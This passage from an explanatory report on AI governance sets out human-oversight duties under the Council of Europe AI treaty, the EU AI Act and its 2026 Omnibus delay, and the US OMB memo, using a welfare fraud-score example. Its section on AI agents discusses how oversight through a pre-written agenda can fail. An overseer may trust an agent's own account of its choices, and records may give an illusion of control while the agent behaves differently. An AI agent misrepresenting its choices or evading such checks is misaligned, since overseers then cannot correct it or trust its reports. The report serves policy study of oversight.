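The treaty applies directly to public authorities at every level and to private parties that act on their behalf. It therefore covers both the city in the welfare example and a company that scores claimants for the city under contract.

For all other private activity, such as a bank's loan decisions or an employer's hiring, Article 3 requires states to "address risks and impacts". Each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main duties and principles (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. The drafts of 2022 and early 2023 had covered public and private actors alike.

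The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway promises to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without naming a law. The EU promises to do the same through the AI Act for companies that market, supply or use AI systems within its territory. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make a declaration, and any party may change its declaration later.

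On paper, a rejected loan applicant in Norway should therefore get the information she needs to contest the decision, while Ukraine could rely on an industry code. Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ so clearly in practice, because both leave the state to choose its measures. The EU's declaration is the easiest to check because it refers to a specific statute. But the EU can amend that statute. In July 2026, two months after making the declaration, it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

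The treaty's exclusions are broad. A state need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also be exempt. The treaty does not define national security. Exempt activities must still respect democratic institutions and comply with the state's existing obligations under international human rights law. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

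The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The treaty exempts research and development as long as the system is not yet available for use and the testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption would cover a laboratory test on invented welfare files but not a trial that decided real people's payments.

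### Supervision without a court

Article 26 requires each state to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. It can be an existing data protection authority or equality body. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report also accepts oversight functions inside a government body, if they are sufficiently separate from the officials they supervise.

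The first draft required national supervisory authorities and provided for a procedure that could lead to a system being banned. Stoyanova finds no link in the final text between the oversight bodies and the remedies in Articles 14 and 15. By contrast, under the revised Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, supervisory authorities can issue decisions on violations, impose administrative penalties and go to court. She also notes that the Explanatory Report mentions the oversight bodies' distance from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, which may influence the technical standards these bodies rely on.

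A Conference of the Parties brings together representatives of the governments that have joined the treaty. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and addresses the risks from private ones. The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty, and it has no fixed schedule of meetings. Parties that disagree about the treaty must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

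The treaty does not create a court or a procedure for individuals to complain to an international body. A claimant in a Council of Europe member state can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but the case would rest on the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Signatures and ratifications

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately.

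The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 15 May 2026 during a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved ratification in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The treaty takes effect at least three months after both requirements are met. Even if four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force only on 1 April 2027.

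The treaty had ten signatories, including the United States, on the day it opened, and Albania, North Macedonia and Armenia signed in 2026. Of these, only the EU has ratified it. American ratification looks unlikely for now, given that in New Delhi the White House rejected global AI governance.

Some websites nevertheless report that the treaty is in force or was about to be. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified the treaty. None of the three had ratified it by October 2026.

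### Is the treaty too weak to matter?

Critics of the treaty object mainly to what it leaves unspecified. The experts who proposed it wanted it to spell out what existing rights mean when AI is involved. It could have stated, for instance, that the right to a fair trial allows defendants to contest AI-assisted evidence. Stoyanova concludes that Article 4 does not do this, since it only refers back to the obligations states already have.

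The drafters relied on human rights law to supply the treaty's detail, but that law has barely begun to deal with AI. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system. Its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

The negotiations removed significant protections, including a duty to justify public-sector AI before using it. The first draft required an appropriate legal basis for every use of AI in the public sector, and a prior assessment of whether the use was necessary and proportionate. The city would have had to justify the fraud software before scoring anyone. The next draft limited the duty to systems that substantially inform decisions, and by July 2023 the duty was gone. Human rights law still requires a legal basis and proportionality when a public body interferes with a right such as private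 life, but the claimant first has to show that the software interfered with her rights.

Stoyanova nevertheless argues that the treaty is not necessarily weaker than the AI Act because it lacks risk categories. The Act's stricter duties depend on how a system is classified, and some systems in sensitive areas can avoid the high-risk label, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The treaty's general duties have no such exception and cover any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Within the EU, however, some of the Act's exceptions could limit the treaty's practical effect, because the EU has decided to implement the treaty exclusively through the Act and other relevant EU law.

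The treaty may matter most as an aid to interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it decides what the Convention requires, and Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to help it develop more concrete standards. In her view, the principle of dignity and autonomy could in some contexts support a right not to be subject to a decision generated by AI. The court might not have to wait for every government to ratify the treaty, since in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) it took account of treaty provisions that Turkey had not accepted.

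This route is slow and closed to people in Canada, Japan and the United States, which are outside the court's jurisdiction. It also requires judges to read more into the principles than the negotiators were willing to write down. A government defending its welfare software could argue that the treaty was not meant to create new rights, and that the drafters considered a right to human review and removed it.

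## The European Union's duty to build systems that people can oversee

The EU wrote human oversight into binding law, whereas the Council of Europe's negotiators left it to a commentary on their treaty. EU law gives part of the duty to the companies that build AI systems. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to put suitable people in charge of it. No authority can enforce either article yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed both until December 2027 at the earliest.

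### From the provider to the deployer

The Act calls the developer of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the welfare example, the vendor of the fraud software is the provider and the city is the deployer. If the city's own programmers had written the software, the city would be both.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lets the vendor either build safeguards into the software where technically feasible, or specify measures for the city to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could block a payment cut until an official has opened the claimant's file. The vendor could instead write in the manual that officials must open the file first. This is cheaper, but the safeguard then depends on how busy the office is. In both cases, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

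Article 26 requires the city to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The city must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers people's rights. It must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 86 gives claimants a right to an explanation, and Article 27 requires the city to assess the system's effects on rights before first using it.

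*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split between design, the provider's job, and organisation, the deployer's. The split allows each side to blame the other. If officials approve every score, the vendor can say that its override button works, and the city can say that the screen is confusing.

### What the overseer must be able to do

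Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to these abilities. One of the guide's examples is a fictional system for awarding aid to families, which is similar to the income support case.

The officials must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. The vendor should therefore tell the city if, for example, it trained the software on very few self-employed claimants, whose incomes vary from month to month. An official who handles thirty files a week won't notice that flags in one district have doubled, so somebody needs a separate screen that covers all the files. AESIA recommends showing officials, in plain language, how accurate past predictions were and whether similar families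 get similar results.

The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest item on the list, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. A warning at the top of the screen might be enough to comply. AESIA suggests a stronger measure, a "forced error" mode for test environments. In this mode, the software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the official has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right amount. The results could show the city which officials need more training, or whether the screen makes errors hard to spot.

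Officials also need to interpret the output correctly. Suppose a score of 82 means that the software ranks a claimant as riskier than 82% of the others. An official might misread it as an 82% chance of fraud. Even if all 20 fraudulent claimants in a group of 1,000 were among the 180 with the highest scores, the other 160 would be innocent. The screen should therefore explain the scale and show which facts raised the score. AESIA also recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the result to change.

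The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The vendor can build an override function, but only the city can authorize officials to use it. If an official can accept a score with one click but must write a page of reasons to depart from it, he has a good reason to accept it even though he has the power to refuse. AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the official finally decided. A manager who sees that someone has accepted a thousand scores in a row then has grounds to look into it, although the scores may have been right.

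Finally, a person must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a "safe state". A robot arm is usually safe when it stands still, but if the city's welfare software also releases payments, switching it off could leave every claimant without money. For that software, a safe state would have to mean that payments continue at the last amount until staff can take over.

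Neither article sets a minimum time per case. An official with 400 files and a 40-hour week has six minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a few bank statements. A claimant's lawyer could argue that oversight at this speed is not effective, or that the city has failed to support its overseers. But no court can rule on either argument under the AI Act until the duties apply.

Article 14(4) also leaves open whether an official has to approve each decision. AESIA thinks high-risk uses usually call for case-by-case approval, even when there are many cases, and says so expressly for family aid. It advises against "on the loop" designs because damage to people's rights can be hard to reverse. Baum and Laux place the overseer on the loop, but the disagreement is partly about definitions. AESIA uses the term only for correction after the fact, while Baum and Laux include a veto before a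 decision takes effect. Case-by-case approval keeps the claimant's payments running if officials fall behind, but the city might still need the separate overseer Baum and Laux propose.

### Two people for a biometric match

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with those in a large database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requires a gate, while a switch is enough for the rest of Article 14.

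The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Two colleagues could therefore comply, provided that they check the match separately. The second check is worth much less if the person doing it has already seen the first one's answer.

EU or national law can remove the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, yet a border guard might be able to follow a less strict procedure than a stadium operator. There is a practical case for an exception in emergencies, because a police officer looking for a missing child may not have time to find a second qualified colleague, but the exemption as worded also applies outside emergencies.

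### How a system becomes high-risk, and how it can avoid the label

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one such as a medical device or a lift, if product safety law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

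A system on the list can still escape the label under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. The Act names four situations in which this can be the case:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming forms by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
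- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares an assessment that someone else will make, for instance by translating a claimant's documents.

In most of these cases, a person makes the assessment and the software helps. Human involvement can therefore take a system out of the high-risk class, so that Article 14 no longer applies. A vendor that convincingly claims that officials make the real decision no longer has to design the software so that officials can decide well. This is reasonable for a tool that sorts forms but riskier for one that summarises a claimant's file, because an official who reads only the summary may never learn what the software left out.

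The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour or economic situation. The fraud score does this, so the presence of an official would not exempt it. The vendor could still argue that a score that only selects files for inspection is not on the list, since it does not grant or revoke anything.

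The provider classifies its own system. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed in 2025 to abolish this registration. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it but deleted two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. National authorities can still request the full assessment. A journalist or a claimants' group will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider invokes, but not the provider's reasoning.

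### Who writes the European standard on oversight

The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" is too vague for an engineer to test. The EU therefore relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn legal requirements into specifications. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but they must then show that it works. Most listed systems, including welfare software, do not need an outside assessor, so a standard may be the nearest thing to an external check on the provider's own judgment.

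Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards organisations. The Commission asked them for AI standards in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and its working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is responsible for human oversight.

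In late 2025 the committee still planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in a single document, which AESIA cites in its guide. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN still listed it as a draft in November, so providers cannot yet rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

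CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced one AI Act standard, on quality management systems, in July. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard deals more with how a provider runs its organisation than with what an official sees on a screen.

The contents list that DIN published for the oversight draft is more specific than Article 14. It includes sections on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It separates measures for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists separate functional requirements for "disregard", "override" and "reverse", and rules on the independence of people who review biometric matches.

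Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, questions whether such committees should do this work at all. It argued to the Commission that harmonised standards had until then dealt mainly with product safety, and that the AI Act was the first law to use them for fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) replied that it "is not responsible for the content they produce" and can only decide whether to endorse a finished standard. The group complained about transparency and inclusiveness, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

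The complaint grew stronger in October 2025, when the standards bodies decided to speed up key AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft ends with a positive vote, they can skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that they also asked JTC 21 to finish drafts in small groups of "already active experts". This favours organisations that could already afford to send people to meetings. A welfare rights group that first read the oversight draft in August could comment, but the published standard might not reflect its comments. The group would also have had to pay for the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that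 an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, but a draft is not yet a harmonised standard.

The case for having the committees write the specifications is that somebody has to, and parliaments are bad at it. The European Commission's request required the committees to let small companies and societal groups take part, and ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, helped write the quality management standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission reviews the substance of each standard before it takes legal effect. A court can still find that a system violates someone's rights, whatever standard the vendor followed.

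The section on overload shows how technical questions might be separated from political ones. Engineers and psychologists can measure how many files an official can check in a day before he starts to miss errors, but how many missed errors claimants should have to put up with is a political and legal question. If the standard sets a workload limit, that limit will settle both questions.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

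The European Parliament approved the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as welfare, hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
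| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are on the market before the duties apply | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems on the market before the duties apply | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

In the recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and member states that had not set up their authorities in time. It argues that keeping the original date under those conditions would have raised costs more than was justified. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the duties only once standards and other support were available, or on the two current dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed, so another late standard would not by itself delay the duties again.

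More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, had opposed the wider digital package in November 2025 as a rollback of fundamental rights. The main objection concerning oversight is that the delay burdens people subject to these systems, who did nothing to cause it. The city can keep using its fraud score for another sixteen months without the design for human oversight that Article 14 requires, and if it installs the software before December 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply.

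Private systems can stay outside the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and perhaps not to improve an old product.

The delay matters more than the recitals suggest for buyers with little bargaining power, such as a small city. The recitals state that the level of protection will not fall. Data protection and equality law continue to apply, and Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions. But neither body of law requires a vendor to build an override function or to explain the scale of a score to the official who reads it.

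Other amendments affect oversight. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter Article 26 rule on the competence of overseers remains, but applies only from December 2027. For regulated products, the Commission can limit the application of Article 14 where sector-specific law protects people equally well. Machinery moves almost entirely to its own safety regulation, which must include comparable requirements by August 2028.

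The Omnibus loosened the rules but also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

### AI agents and oversight in advance

That wording fits a system that only produces a score for a person to act on. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Suppose the city replaces its fraud score with an agent that requests bank records, compares addresses, writes to claimants and recommends a suspension. If the agent takes 40 steps on each of 400 files, an official who spends ten seconds checking each step would need more than 44 hours. Checking only the final recommendation is faster but may miss harm from the earlier steps. Each letter to a claimant might be reasonable on its own, but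 five letters in two weeks, each with its own deadline, could lead to her losing the benefit.

Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's actions cannot be enough. Approving every step removes the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent, and reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Over time it declines so many meetings that a student loses contact with her supervisor, though no single refusal looks wrong.

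They propose that the person responsible should write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, a structured set of rules, constraints and values, with conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to a person. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards the overseer compares the agent's logs and justifications with the agenda and revises it for the next round. For the welfare agent, the agenda might forbid more than one request for documents at a time, give priority to keeping a household's income stable, and require an official's decision before any payment stops, which would restore human approval at the one step where the claimant could lose her income.

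It is uncertain whether this would count as oversight under Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues reply that setting the agenda is part of an agent's time in use, which has its own phases of specification, action and inspection. They match the properties their approach requires to the list in Article 14(4). If people can inspect the agent's actions against the agenda, they can understand and monitor the agent. An agenda written as reasons helps them interpret what the agent does, and being able to modify the agenda, combined with technical tripwires, helps them override or stop the agent.

 

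Baum and colleagues omit automation bias from their mapping, although an overseer could rely too readily on the agent's account of its own choices. They do acknowledge the related danger that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control and satisfy an auditor without changing what the agent does.

On their account, whoever sets the agenda must answer for harm within the scope of that role, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Answering for harm means giving reasons, and does not automatically bring blame or liability. If the agent fails to follow a sound agenda because of how its provider built it, the provider must answer as well.

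The proposal is a philosophical account without experiments. It covers a single person who supervises one or more agents and leaves out cases in which an institution is responsible, so a city would need more than the framework offers. The agenda would contain choices about how to treat poor households, which an elected council should probably make rather than one official. Baum and colleagues also concede that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. Similarly, from December 2027 the Act prohibits providers from putting a new agent on the market for a listed high-risk use if people cannot effectively oversee it.

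EU law has so far adapted to AI agents mainly in its administrative details. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. It also makes the Commission's AI Office supervise many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. These would include many agents from the large AI companies, but national authorities would still supervise a city that uses such an agent.

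The city may also take on more duties than it expects. An agent that a company sells for general office work is not on the high-risk list, but if the city uses it to decide on benefits, the city becomes the provider under Article 25 and must meet the design requirements itself. The original company must normally help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues raise the harder case of an agent that is already high-risk and for which the city only writes the agenda. The Act does not settle whether writing the agenda counts as a substantial modification, which would make the city the provider for doing what good oversight requires.

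## National rules outside the European Union

Most democracies outside the EU have no general statutory duty of human oversight. South Korea has one, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that would create one. The United States binds its federal agencies through an administrative memo and asks AI companies for voluntary commitments. Japan and Taiwan have AI statutes without penalties, while India, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia rely mainly on guidance and on laws they wrote for other purposes. A use of fraud scores that is illegal in one country may therefore only go against guidance in another.

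### The American memo on federal AI

The American rule closest to Article 14 of the AI Act is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, applies to all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices. Cities, states and private companies are also outside its scope, so a city in Ohio could use the fraud score without following the memo, but the Social Security Administration could not.

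President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI when he returned to office, but OMB's current memo keeps many of the risk practices from the one it issued under President Biden in 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. This advocacy led to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which influenced the first memo.

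The strict rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the Biden version covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The new wording is narrower. For example, an official who reads a fraud score alongside six other documents could admit that the score influenced his decision but deny that it was a principal basis for it.

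A use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by having an official make the final decision. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an official who disagrees has to give the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system in advance, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure human oversight, offer a way to appeal and take feedback from the public. The oversight rule requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. Unlike the AI Act, it does not list what the overseer must be able to do. OMB accepts that some systems, such as safety mechanisms that prevent immediate harm, have to act before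 a person can intervene.

People affected by a decision must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can use an appeals process it already has. The US Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that Social Security disability payments may stop before a full hearing, so a claimant might lose her benefits before she gets a review.

Agencies can also legally skip some of the practices. A pilot project is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it and, where possible, people can opt out. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, in most cases, publish a summary.

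An agency must stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet the minimum practices. Most national rules attach a weaker consequence to a failure of oversight. But the memo creates no rights for anyone outside government, so a claimant could not go to court merely because the agency had skipped the testing. Enforcement depends on the agency itself, OMB, inspectors general and anyone who reads the published inventories of AI uses.

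### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices or switch the systems off. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

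Other agencies' statements did not match their records. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had published no update and did not reply to the reporters. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match, but the minimum practices do not.

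Accounts of DHS's transparency differ. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found the required information in the department's January inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. GAO checked before the April deadline, and it looked at whether the required entries were present. An inventory can have all of those entries and still contain little information about how often a face match is wrong.

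Brookings analysed the inventories for 2025, in which 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them high-impact. Over 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk. The inventories cover the year before the deadline, so the figure is better evidence of how much work remained than of how many agencies broke the rule.

Reclassification may be a bigger problem than missing paperwork. Among the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept their stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the stricter label. In April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy also removed the label from a total of three systems,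 according to FedScoop. Some of these changes look reasonable, since one of the three systems was Microsoft's general office assistant, Copilot. But removing the label ends the duties altogether, while a waiver has to be justified again each year, which may explain why agencies rarely use waivers. The Department of Energy has a waiver for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although it does not classify the tool as high-impact.

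The personnel office has since encouraged a narrow reading of the high-impact category. In August 2026 it told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The AI Act, by contrast, lists software that evaluates candidates as high-risk. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called on the agency to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had not identified any such uses in the spring.

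Human oversight also needs staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called the situation there untenable. This is one official's view of one department, but hiring data also suggest a shortage across the government. The government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published its analysis. Contractors had helped build 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the origin. Officials therefore often supervise software whose code they have never seen, and OMB allows them to test such software by entering queries and examining the answers.

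The guidance also has gaps. GAO has recommended that OMB tell agencies how to measure effects on privacy and how to make sure that people who interact with government AI understand what they are consenting to.

### Voluntary commitments for AI companies

The White House has mostly relied on agreements with companies that develop advanced AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models.

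A company can decline to take part without violating the order. But after the suspension of Anthropic's two models ten days later, a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. It is also voluntary, and the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

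An audit of this kind may reveal that a model is dangerous or that its developer has poor security, but it would not reveal that a benefits office gives its staff six minutes to check each of the model's recommendations.

### The dispute over state laws and the bills in Congress

The US Congress has not passed a general AI law, and states have partly filled the gap. Colorado and California, for example, have given individuals rights concerning automated decisions. The Trump administration sees many state rules as an obstacle to American companies competing with China. Together with Republicans in Congress, it has tried to limit these rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

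In 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill. A Republican congressman proposed a temporary moratorium that September, according to the news site Common Dreams. In December 2025 the President signed an order on a national policy framework for AI, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for legislation. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court but cannot repeal those laws. States continued to pass AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

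Preemption had some support among Democrats. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July and provided for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with requirements that depended on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the aim as uniform national standards instead of a patchwork.

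Scott Peters, a Democrat, gave the same reason for supporting the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument has some force, because a developer releases the same model in all fifty states, and fifty different reporting forms add little safety. It is weaker for welfare or hiring software, because a federal law on frontier models would remove state rules without replacing them.

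According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three major AI proposals were before the US Congress by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.
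- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Celeste Maloy of Utah, the proposal's Republican backer, wants to leave room for her state's own safeguards. Her co-sponsor Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

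The draft would let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The welfare example uses nearly the same phrase for a different problem. Here the overseer would be an engineer who keeps control over how a company builds its next model, and a claimant's caseworker would gain no power to reject a score.

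### Statutes in South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil

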